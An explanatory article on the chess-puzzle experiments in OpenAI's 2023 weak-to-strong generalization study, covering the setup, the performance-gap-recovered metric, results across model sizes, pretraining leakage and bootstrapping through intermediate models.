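# Chess move prediction in OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization study

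## What was the study testing, and how did it score success?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on a less capable model's answers, including its mistakes, becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, released on 14 December 2023. They looked for the effect in three kinds of task, including chess, where a language model reads the moves of a game so far and has to name the best next move.

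A revised version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), appeared the following July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna and was published in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, volume 235, pages 4971 to 5012. The experiments are the same, but some of the wording is softer. For example, the 2023 list of findings included the claim that today's training methods "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work, while the 2024 version of that sentence uses "may" instead.

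### The problem behind the study

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably check whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run, so the ratings used for training would be unreliable.

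OpenAI had set up a team for this problem five months earlier. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as the team's leaders, promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and set a four-year deadline. The weak-to-strong paper was the team's first, according to OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

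The team wanted to run an experiment that needs a model broadly more capable than the people supervising it, which nobody had in 2023. So the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Leike, a co-author of the study, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the aim was to draw out the large model's abilities as if its trainers had correct answers to train it on.

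With a small model standing in for human supervisors, researchers get results quickly because they don't need human raters, and they can pair models of any two sizes. More importantly, they can choose tasks with known answers, withhold those answers from the large model during training, and then use them to score it.

### The three training runs

A pretrained model, in this study, is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and has had no other training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task, each paired with a target answer, and adjusts the network's existing weights to make those answers more likely. Every comparison in the study rests on three rounds of fine-tuning:

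1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers. They then run it on fresh examples from the same task and record its predictions. These predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the fresh examples, with the weak labels as targets. Nothing in the data marks which labels are mistaken.
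3. **Strong ceiling.** They start again from the same large pretrained model and fine-tune it on correct answers.

The researchers then test all the models on the same questions and score them against the correct answers. The supervisor has to label examples it wasn't trained on, because it might otherwise reproduce the correct answers it saw in training, and its labels would overstate its ability.

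The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after ordinary fine-tuning on good data. Burns and colleagues loosely describe it as everything the model knows about the task, but a better training recipe might produce a higher score.

The researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which could favour methods that happen to suit these particular tests. As a partial safeguard, they developed the methods without using GPT-4, their largest model, or about half of the language datasets.

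### Why a student might surpass its teacher

It is not obvious that the student should ever do better than the supervisor. Fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and if it did so perfectly, it would make the same mistakes and get the same score. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that plain fine-tuning should lead to this imitation if training data is unlimited.

The researchers expected something better because they distinguish teaching a skill from eliciting one. Teaching gives the model an ability it lacks, so a poor teacher is a serious handicap. Eliciting gets the model to apply an ability it already has from pretraining. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have much of what it needs to judge whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which task the trainers want done, and labels with many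 errors may still do that. Chess fits this description fairly well, because the pretraining data included chess games and the larger models could already find some of the right moves without fine-tuning.

How much the errors matter depends on whether the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting, using science questions from the SciQ dataset. They trained simple linear classifiers on a mid-sized language model's internal representations of the questions. In one version, the supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student was able to copy it exactly and barely improved on it. In another version, they flipped some of the correct answers at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's had been. The student then scored well above the accuracy of its labels.

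The random errors cancel out over thousands of examples because nothing in a question predicts whether its label was flipped, so the classifier learns the consistent pattern in the correct labels. But when the supervisor is a real small model, its mistakes tend to follow patterns too, and a student can partly learn them.

EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the basic setup with openly available models, describes the situation in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the true one, because the flawed rule produced them. But pretraining may have given the student a stronger prior for the true rule. Success therefore depends on the student not fitting the labels too well, even though it is trained to fit them.

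Theorists have since tried to make the idea of elicitation precise. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a two-layer neural network that learns to score inputs. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed each task down to a small subspace of the possible inputs, of dimension $s$, but has not found the exact direction that matters within it. They then prove that training on a weak model's outputs finds this direction in a number of steps that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on the much larger dimension of the full input. They assume this prior knowledge rather than prove it, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4 had the equivalent for any particular task. Unlike the OpenAI students, the strong model in their analysis also generates its own training inputs.

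Other accounts rely less on prior knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier theories by the advantage they give the student: more capacity than the teacher, stronger or different regularization (constraints that discourage a close fit to the training data), or training that stops before the student learns all the teacher's errors. It then studies students without any of these advantages. In its linear regression setting, the student sees only a limited number of labelled inputs, and that limit alone prevents it from reproducing its teacher exactly.

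### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, Burns and colleagues needed a score that takes account of where the supervisor started and how far the student could have gone. They defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{supervisor score}}$$

In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, a large student model trained on its labels solves 28%, and the same large model solves 60% when trained on correct answers. The student gained 8 points out of a possible 40, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 8/40, or 0.2. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if every label had been correct. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, so a student that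 solved 18% of the puzzles would have a PGR of −0.05.

PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, not how good the model is at the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a larger student has a ceiling of 80% and also solves 28% of the puzzles after training on the weak labels. Its accuracy is the same as the smaller student's, but its PGR is 8/60, or about 0.13. So a PGR that falls as students get larger doesn't by itself mean that the larger students play worse. They may play equally well, or even a little better, and still fall further short of their ceilings. Interpreting the chess results therefore requires both PGR and plain accuracy.

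PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score and the ceiling are close. If they are 20% and 22%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's test score changes PGR by 0.5.

Later researchers have kept the formula but changed its inputs. EleutherAI replaces accuracy with ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, uses prediction error, where lower is better, so it reverses the subtractions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, makes PGR the target for AI agents that design and run their own weak-to-strong experiments. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the 2023 authors, also worked on it. PGR values from these papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

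### The models and the test beds

The 2023 study used models from the GPT-4 family that had been pretrained but had not received the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and differ mainly in scale. "Size" here means pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation used to pretrain a model. The largest model, GPT-4 itself, took around ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The plots in both versions of the paper show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

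Leike calls compute a "pretty imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. He says, only as an illustration, that the team was aiming at models less than four orders of magnitude beyond human level, and that he would put superintelligence at more than ten. On that scale, the study's widest gaps between weak and strong models are larger than the gap the team hoped to cross.

The paper often refers to a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, meaning a model with roughly GPT-2's capability. GPT-2 itself, which OpenAI released in 2019, is not in the study's model series, and neither are GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Summaries often miss this distinction. Awano and Suzuki, for instance, describe GPT-4 in their introduction as training on labels from GPT-2.

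Burns and colleagues name two differences between these models and future superhuman ones, and both could make their results look too good. First, pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the tasks, so the large models had already been trained on the kind of human-level performance the researchers were trying to elicit. A superhuman skill would have no such examples and might be harder to elicit. Second, future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors. A model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors, whereas the large models in the study had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of small models.

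The researchers tested the setup on 22 language datasets, each converted to a choice between two answers; on chess puzzles from Lichess; and on the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would favour. In chess, students trained directly on weak labels recovered more than 40% of the gap in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language datasets. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one, recovered part of the lost PGR.

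## How did chess puzzles become a test of weak supervision?

A chess puzzle is a position in which the solver has to find the one move that is clearly better than the rest. Puzzles suit a weak-to-strong experiment because a chess engine has already worked out the answers, so researchers can score a model without relying on human judgement.

### From a Lichess game to a text prompt

The puzzles come from ordinary games on Lichess, a free online chess server. Lichess searches its users' games with Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, for positions with a single best move, or several such moves in a row. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) gives the engine's search budget as 40 million nodes, or positions examined. In many of these puzzles, the opponent has just made a mistake, and the solution exploits it. Lichess users then try the puzzles, and the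 site adjusts each puzzle's difficulty rating according to which players solve it.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues turned these puzzles into a machine-learning dataset to test whether a neural network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for more steps. They trained their networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above that. The input was a stack of twelve 8-by-8 grids, one for each type of piece in each colour. The network had to mark the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to, and an answer was correct only if both squares matched the solution. As the group explains in a companion paper, *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021), the grids leave out whether a player may still castle or capture en passant (a special pawn capture that is legal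 only immediately after certain moves).

Burns and colleagues kept the puzzles but changed their format to match GPT-4's pretraining data, which included chess games written as lists of moves in the standard Portable Game Notation (PGN). Each prompt lists every move of the original game up to the puzzle position, and the model writes the next one.

A move list contains the castling and en passant information that the grids lack, but it doesn't show the board, so the model has to work out where the pieces stand from all the moves played so far. The researchers print two example puzzles, an easier one whose prompt contains 43 moves, counting both players, and a harder one with 82. The model also has to answer immediately, without writing out any analysis first. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, describes later experiments in which testers had models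 repeat the whole game before answering, to help the models reconstruct the position.

### A worked example

The easier of the two puzzles is rated 695. Its prompt begins "1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5" and ends "21. Be3 21... b6 22. Rc1 22...". A number with one dot introduces White's move and a number with three dots introduces Black's, so the move to predict is Black's 22nd. Capital letters stand for pieces (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight), and a move without one is a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture and a "+" a check.

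Playing through the moves gives the position below, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in small letters:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . p q . . . . .
5  . . . . . b . .
4  . . . Q . . . .
3  P . . . B . . .
2  . P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has just moved a rook to c1, where it attacks Black's queen on c6. The correct answer is Qxc1+, in which Black's queen takes the rook and gives check. White can take the queen with the bishop from e3, but that bishop was blocking Black's rook on the e-file. Once it leaves, the rook moves to e1 and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns on f2, g2 and h2 shut the king in. White's only other legal reply to Qxc1+ is to block with the queen on d1, but Black's queen takes it, which is also checkmate.

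Suppose a weak supervisor answers Qe6 instead, a wrong answer invented here for illustration. The move is legal and looks sensible, since it takes the queen out of danger and leaves material equal, but it misses a forced win. The student's training set would then pair this prompt with "Qe6", and fine-tuning would make the student more likely to write Qe6 here, even if the pretrained model already favoured Qxc1+.

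Moving an attacked queen to safety is usually good chess, so a small model that has learned to do this might also do it in many puzzles where it is the wrong move, and the student might learn the same habit from it.

### Training and test settings

Burns and colleagues sampled the puzzles at random from the dataset. They used 50,000 with correct answers to train the weak supervisors, another 50,000 for weak-to-strong training, and 5,000 for testing. When they trained through intermediate model sizes, they used a new set of 50,000 for each step.

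Each fine-tuning run made five passes (epochs) through the training puzzles with a batch size of 32, which comes to about 7,800 updates to the model's weights. The researchers didn't use early stopping, which ends training when a score on separate validation examples stops improving. A student that began to copy its supervisor's errors partway through would have kept training on them until the end.

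The researchers produced the weak labels by running each supervisor at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a language model's output is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. This gives a hard label, which is a single answer without the probabilities of the alternatives. If a supervisor gave the wrong move, Qe6, a probability of 45% and the right move, Qxc1+, a probability of 40%, the hard label would be just Qe6. A soft label would have included both probabilities.

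The researchers collected test answers in the same way. A model's score is the percentage of the 5,000 test puzzles for which it wrote the correct move. With that many puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of several points between two models is unlikely to come from the choice of test puzzles. This calculation leaves out any variation between training runs.

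### What the models had already seen

The pretraining data included only games by players with a rating of at least 1800 in Elo, the standard chess rating system, which is roughly the level of a strong club player. Pretraining therefore taught the models to predict what a fairly good player would do next, while solving the puzzles requires finding the best move. These are often the same move, but good players also miss tactics, and a model that predicts their moves accurately will predict some of their oversights.

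Chess is a slightly better stand-in for superhuman tasks than it might first appear, because the people whose games were in the models' pretraining data were weaker than the engine that supplied the answers. The data included many good moves but no reliable sign of which ones were best.

The chess appendix doesn't give the source of the game records, so they could have included some of the games the puzzles came from. If so, a model might have been trained on a puzzle's exact position followed by the player's move, which could have been the solution or a blunder.

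Because the prompts look like the pretraining data, the researchers could also test pretrained models on the puzzles without fine-tuning them. The pretrained model continues the game, and its score is the zero-shot baseline. A student that scores below this baseline would have done better without the weak labels.

Willison suggests that these game records explain why, as of November 2024, only OpenAI's models had shown any skill at chess. His guess is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar models pretrained with and without the games.

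### What counts as an error

A model gets a point for the listed move and nothing for any other answer. In the worked example, 50 of Black's 51 legal moves score zero, as would any illegal move. Qe6, which keeps the game level, scores the same as Qxg2+, which gives away the queen for a pawn. In the study's other tasks the model classifies or compares given options, but here it has to generate the answer itself, so guessing earns almost no points.

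This all-or-nothing scoring would be unfair in most chess positions, where several moves are about equally good. It is more reasonable for puzzles because Lichess selects positions with a unique best move. The second-best move may still be good, though, and later experiments have examined how strong the "wrong" answers are.

Puzzles that ask for checkmate in one move are one exception to uniqueness, because several moves may give mate. Lichess accepts any of them from its users, but its database lists only one. According to Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* page, about 960,000 of its 6.35 million puzzles, or 15%, are one-move puzzles. Only some of these will have a second solution, and the proportion may have been different in the older collection that OpenAI used. Burns and colleagues don't mention allowing for alternative checkmates, so their scores may be slightly too low for every model, including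 the strong ceiling.

The scoring can also be too generous. A human solver on Lichess has to play the whole solution, but the models only had to find the first move. In the worked example, a model that takes any piece it can capture with check would write Qxc1+ and get full credit, even if it had not calculated the checkmate that follows.

### What outsiders can rebuild

The study's models and pretraining data are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the chess experiments exactly. The code that Burns and colleagues released re-implements the setup only for tasks with two possible answers, and according to its documentation, its settings differ from those in the paper.

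The puzzles are easier to recover, since Lichess has placed them in the public domain. EleutherAI has published about 1.48 million of the roughly 3.9 million puzzles that were in the Lichess database in May 2024, using the same move-list format. The collection is meant to match OpenAI's puzzles as closely as possible. It includes the set that Schwarzschild and colleagues compiled, except for 26,079 puzzles that Lichess had since removed. EleutherAI left these out because it assumed Lichess had a good reason for removing them.

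In the raw Lichess files, the stored position is from one move before the puzzle begins, and the first move in the solution column is the opponent's. In the worked example, that move would be White's Rc1, which has to go into the prompt, and the second move, Qxc1+, becomes the target. A researcher who overlooked this would train models to predict the opponent's move instead of the solution.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, have already reused the format with EleutherAI's data. Pavel Izmailov, a lead author on the OpenAI study, is a co-author. Their paper is about how much reusable structure a model can learn from a dataset, and it doesn't involve weak supervisors. They pretrained small models on Lichess games written in one of two orders. In the first, the moves came before the final board. In the second, the board came first and the model had to predict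 the moves that led to it. They then fine-tuned a version with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples from each of two tasks: solving puzzles rated above 2000, and judging which side stands better and by how much.

The two orders led to about the same accuracy on the puzzles, but the models that had seen the board first were significantly better at judging positions. Finzi and colleagues think that predicting the moves from the board forced these models to develop a richer internal representation of it. If they are right, the puzzle score did not reflect a real difference in what the models had learned about chess, though this may only be because the puzzles were too hard for such a small model to show it.

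## What happened when small models' moves trained much larger models?

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned each student on its supervisor's moves in one step, with nothing added to help it get past the supervisor's mistakes. Students only a little larger than their supervisors became clearly better than them at solving puzzles, but students that were far larger often ended up hardly better.

### Accuracy and PGR across model sizes

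The study repeated the experiment with many pairs of models. The supervisors' pretraining compute ranged from roughly a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's, and the largest student was GPT-4. The researchers published the chess accuracies only as curves plotted against student size, with one curve for each supervisor.

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero. Students of the same small supervisor reached about the same accuracy whatever their size, so GPT-4 gained little from its much greater compute. PGR rose substantially with larger supervisors and could exceed 40% when the size gap was small. But for any one supervisor, PGR fell as the students got larger.

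PGR probably rises with supervisor size partly because larger supervisors find more of the right moves and so provide better labels. Label quality can't explain why PGR falls as students get larger, because all the students of one supervisor learn from the same labels.

In the 2023 version, Burns and colleagues add that the accuracy curves "appear concave, potentially exhibiting inverse scaling". Inverse scaling means that a score gets worse as models get larger. A concave curve bends downwards, so on this plot, which has a logarithmic scale for compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds less accuracy than the one before. Such a curve might keep rising slowly, level off, or peak and then drop, and only the drop would be inverse scaling.

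Burns and colleagues omit that sentence from the 2024 version. Elsewhere in both versions, they write that the curves flatten as the gap widens, which is the safer description. A small drop would be hard to confirm. If two models each solve about a quarter of the 5,000 test puzzles, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 0.9 percentage points, and scores would also vary between training runs.

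### Why a falling PGR is ambiguous

PGR can fall whether students get better, stay the same or get worse. In the invented scores below, the supervisor always solves 20% of the puzzles. The top row shows a student slightly larger than the supervisor, and the other rows show possible results for a much larger student.

| Student | Student score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger than supervisor | 26% | 35% | 0.40 |
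| Much larger, more accurate | 28% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Much larger, equally accurate | 26% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Much larger, less accurate | 24% | 60% | 0.10 |

The much larger model would have to score 36% to keep a PGR of 0.40. At 28%, it is more accurate than the smaller student, but its PGR is half as high. The 24% row is the only one with inverse scaling in accuracy, meaning that the larger model is less accurate than the smaller one.

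The chess ceilings rose with model size. When accuracy is flat across student sizes and slightly above the supervisor's, a rising ceiling is enough to lower the performance gap recovered (PGR). The drop in PGR still shows that larger students left more of their ability unused.

Burns and colleagues give exact scores for a smaller experiment on image classification, in which the student with the higher PGR was less accurate. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The two students were built on models from DINO, a method for learning from images without labels. The student with a ResNet-50 network scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The student with a ViT-B/8 network scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%.

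### Students that scored below untrained models

Burns and colleagues also compared the students with the zero-shot baseline, the score of the same model without fine-tuning. This baseline rose with model size. Some students of much weaker supervisors scored below it, which means that fine-tuning on the weak labels had made them worse at finding the best move.

A student can lose ability in this way and still beat its supervisor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and a large pretrained model solves 35% without fine-tuning. After training on the supervisor's moves, the large model solves 28%, and with correct answers it would have reached 60%. Its PGR of 0.20 looks like a modest success, but a developer who skipped the fine-tuning would have had a model that solves 7 percentage points more of the puzzles.

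PGR doesn't show the loss because its baseline is the supervisor's score, not the student's score before training. In this example, the student would already have a PGR of (35 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.375, before any training on weak labels.

Copying the supervisor can reduce a much larger model's accuracy more, because the larger model can initially predict more correct moves that the supervisor would miss.

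### Measuring from the untrained model

A different measure takes the untrained model as its starting point. If $s$ is the student's score, $z$ the zero-shot score of the same model and $c$ the ceiling, the recovery from the untrained model is

$$R = \frac{s - z}{c - z}$$

In the example, $R$ is (28 − 35)/(60 − 35), or −0.28. It is negative because the student got worse, while PGR is positive because the student still beat its supervisor.

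Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use a measure of this form, which they call the supervision gap recovered. They worked on a related problem at the same time as the OpenAI team. They chose a different starting point because a strong model with no training on a task may greatly outperform a weak model trained on it, as happened in their own experiments.

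The two measures fit together exactly. Write $w$ for the supervisor's score and $P_0$ for the PGR that the untrained model would get, so that $P_0 = (z - w)/(c - w)$. Then

$$\text{PGR} = P_0 + (1 - P_0)R$$

The $P_0$ term is the student's head start over its supervisor, and the other term is the gain or loss from training on the weak labels. In the chess example, PGR is 0.375 + 0.625 × (−0.28), which is again 0.20, so the student kept a little over half of its head start.

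The large model's head start can account for nearly all of a high PGR. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports scores for a 13-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Its supervisor, a 1-billion-parameter model, answered 43.1% correctly. The large model scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on the small model's labels and 81.2% after training on correct labels. OpenAI's formula gives a PGR of 0.83, but the large model's score before training would already give 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from that earlier score, which gives only 12.2%.

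$R$ can also be more favourable to the student than PGR, because it counts any improvement over the untrained model, even if the student does no better than its supervisor. Suppose that an untrained model solves 10% of the puzzles, its supervisor solves 20%, and the student reaches 20% under a ceiling of 60%. PGR is zero because the student only matched its supervisor, but $R$ is 0.20 because training on the weak labels gained the model 10 of a possible 50 percentage points.

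However, $R$ depends on a fair zero-shot test. A pretrained model may know good moves but score badly because it doesn't write them in the expected form, and $R$ then includes the gain from learning the format. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every model scored 0% before fine-tuning, including those with more than 10 billion parameters. This probably reflects the way they asked for moves as well as the models' weakness at chess. With a starting score of zero, $R$ is just the student's score divided by the ceiling. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the puzzles after training on weak labels, and the ceiling was 54.5%, so $R$ was 0.70. Its supervisor had solved 28.5%, so PGR was only 0.38.

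OpenAI's zero-shot chess scores are easier to interpret because the prompts match the pretraining format. They may still understate the pretrained model's chess ability, since the model predicts a likely human move rather than the best move it could produce.

Instead of using weak supervision or the untrained model, a developer who has some correct labels could train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, compares this option with weak supervision using an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of a strong model trained on the limited set of correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum. When the ratio is below 1, training directly on the correct labels is both more accurate and cheaper.

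By that test, weak supervision would have been a poor choice for chess in practice. The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, and they could have trained GPT-4 on the same puzzles. The result would have been close to the ceiling run, whereas direct training on weak labels fell well short of it when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. But withholding those answers from the student is the point of the experiment. The supervisor's training on them represents whatever has made human supervisors partly competent.

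### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues worry that the models had already seen people do these tasks during pretraining, which could make the results too optimistic. They call this "pretraining leakage". Simple science questions like those in SciQ, for example, very probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form.

Leakage is unusually direct in chess because the pretraining data included game records. These records probably raised a large model's zero-shot score, and so increased the head start that PGR counts as recovery.

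The caveat weakens the good chess results more than the bad ones. Where the gap between supervisor and student was small and PGR exceeded 40%, some of the recovery may have come from moves the student would have found anyway. Large students trained by the smallest supervisors had the same help from pretraining and still barely outperformed them. If leakage made the task artificially easy, these students might have done even worse without it.

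That argument is incomplete, because all the models shared the same pretraining data. The game records helped the supervisors too, and they probably raised the ceilings. Better supervisors produce better labels, but a higher ceiling lowers the PGR for any given student score. Without a series of models pretrained on no chess, it is hard to say how much leakage changed PGR, or even in which direction.

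Leakage may also make the zero-shot comparison unfair to the students. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks familiar from pretraining. Unfinished game records are familiar text for these models. If a skill had never appeared in pretraining, a model that hadn't been fine-tuned might not respond usefully to a prompt for it, and even fine-tuning on poor labels could improve its performance.

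The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO was a check on leakage. The DINO models had learned from images alone, without category labels, so they couldn't be prompted for a category and had no useful zero-shot score. The researchers kept each DINO network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. The PGRs were about 58% and 42%, which shows that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require leakage. These results can't be used to estimate how much leakage contributed to the chess scores, because the task was different and the researchers trained only the final classifier.

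### Did students consistently beat their supervisors?

Burns and colleagues write in the published paper's abstract that students "consistently perform better than their weak supervisors", and they define weak-to-strong generalization by that result. They allow for exceptions in the results section, where they describe PGR as "almost universally positive" and say that students did better in virtually all settings and at almost all model sizes.

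For chess, the claim is well supported when the gap between supervisor and student is small. Chance is unlikely to explain a PGR above 40% unless the supervisor's score was very close to the ceiling. The evidence is weaker for the smallest supervisors. With the invented scores of 20% for the supervisor and 60% for the ceiling, a PGR of 2% would be a gain of 0.8 percentage points, which is about the sampling error when comparing two models on 5,000 puzzles. Many small gains in the same direction would be more convincing than one, but students of the same supervisor share its labels and are tested on the same puzzles, so their results are not independent.

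A large student that clearly beat its small supervisor may not have learned anything useful from it. If a student scores above its supervisor but below its own zero-shot baseline, the result counts as weak-to-strong generalization under the paper's definition, even though training on the weak labels suppressed some of the ability it was supposed to elicit. The zero-shot results are consistent with the claim that students beat their supervisors, but they are a reason not to treat a positive PGR as proof that weak supervision worked.

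A later replication by EleutherAI supports the claim for language classification. EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which every model was almost perfect and found a positive PGR on all 21 others. The replication used only one pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and did not test chess. Its standard recipe also added a loss term that encourages the student to be confident, so most of its results don't come from direct training in OpenAI's sense.

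*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports exceptions outside language and chess, in cases where the supervisor has to label images unlike those it learned from. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption, so PGR was negative. OpenAI's chess experiments couldn't have revealed this kind of failure, because the researchers drew the puzzles for training the supervisor, training the student and testing both at random from the same collection.

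## How much did training through intermediate sizes recover?

Direct training worked better across small size gaps than across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried a method they call bootstrapping. They trained a chain of increasingly large models and had each one label the puzzles for the next. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but did not close the gap to the ceiling.

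### Where the idea came from

Bootstrapping began as a proposal for aligning AI systems, which means getting them to do what their developers intend. Even if people can't supervise a system far more capable than they are, they might be able to align one that is slightly more capable, which could then help them align the next, and so on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this plan in 2014.

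In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) asks how to turn a weak system into a better one by using more time and many copies of it. In his example, a question-answering system can't tell a person whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but the person can work it out by asking how much of each will dissolve in a litre, which the system can answer. Christiano had earlier called this process "bootstrapping" but came to think the term was too broad.

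Worley (2021), in *Bootstrapped alignment*, suggests using an imperfectly aligned AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe to build a reliably aligned one, and doubts that the idea is new. In July 2023, OpenAI published a similar plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". Dickens (2025), in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, argues that companies with such plans are admitting that they can't solve alignment themselves.

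The chess experiment tests only a simple form of the idea. In Christiano's version, the weaker system gets help before it judges or answers anything. In the chess chain, each model just outputs its most likely move, so any improvement must come from how the next model learns from those moves.

### Four models and three rounds of training

Each chain contains four models: a supervisor, two models of intermediate size and the final student. The researchers train them in order:

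1. They fine-tune the smallest model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, exactly as they do for direct training.
2. This model labels 50,000 new puzzles, and the researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model on its moves.
3. The second model labels another 50,000 puzzles, and they fine-tune a third, still larger model on those moves.
4. The third model labels a further 50,000 puzzles, and they fine-tune the final student on them.

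Only the smallest model trains on correct answers. Every later model starts from its own pretrained weights and receives only a list of moves from the model before it.

Each step needs new puzzles because a model might repeat the labels it was trained on, which would make the extra step almost pointless.

The researchers plot the sizes of the intermediate models but don't list them. If the ten-million-fold gap in compute between the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 were split into three steps of equal ratio, each student would have about 215 times the compute of its supervisor, so even these "small" steps can be large.

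The second model in a chain is a directly trained student, because its supervisor trained on correct answers. A chain can therefore start to outperform direct training only with its third model. This may partly explain why larger students gained more.

### What the chain gained

Burns and colleagues found that with bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the models got larger, instead of levelling off as it did under direct training. Bootstrapping also raised PGR, most for the largest students. These results, too, appear only as plots.

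The researchers also used bootstrapping for chess in the paper's opening comparison of methods, where a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. The bootstrapped GPT-4 solved more puzzles than GPT-4 trained directly on the weaker model's labels, but fewer than GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

Rising accuracy alone doesn't show that a chain brings out more of each model's ability, because the ceiling and the zero-shot baseline rise with model size too. Burns and colleagues also plot the bootstrapped students against the zero-shot baseline. Some students of much weaker supervisors score below it, but the researchers don't say whether any were bootstrapped. A bootstrapped student is less likely to fall below the baseline than a directly trained one of the same size, because it tends to score higher.

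The researchers first got positive results from bootstrapping in quicker trials, where they trained only a linear classifier on top of each unchanged pretrained model. In preliminary experiments with full fine-tuning, they saw only small gains on the language classification tasks and none in reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues described bootstrapping slightly more favorably in the 2024 version of their paper than in the 2023 version. In 2023, they called it "a plausible avenue to investigate" and warned that its basic form would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In 2024, they called it "promising" and left out the warning. In OpenAI's announcement of the study, they listed it among methods that showed "signs of life".

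### Why several small steps might beat one large step

Burns and colleagues thought bootstrapping might help in chess because several small steps that each recover a good share of the performance gap could achieve more than one large step that recovers very little. They used the same reasoning to explain why bootstrapping helped less on the other tasks, where PGR didn't fall as the gap widened. They wrote in the 2023 version that this "makes sense intuitively", but presented it as a conjecture in the 2024 version.

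Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, suggests that a chain could help even if PGR did not depend on the gap. Let $s$ be the supervisor's score, $c$ the ceiling of the next model, and $p$ the share of the difference that the next model recovers. Its score is then

$$s' = s + p(c - s)$$

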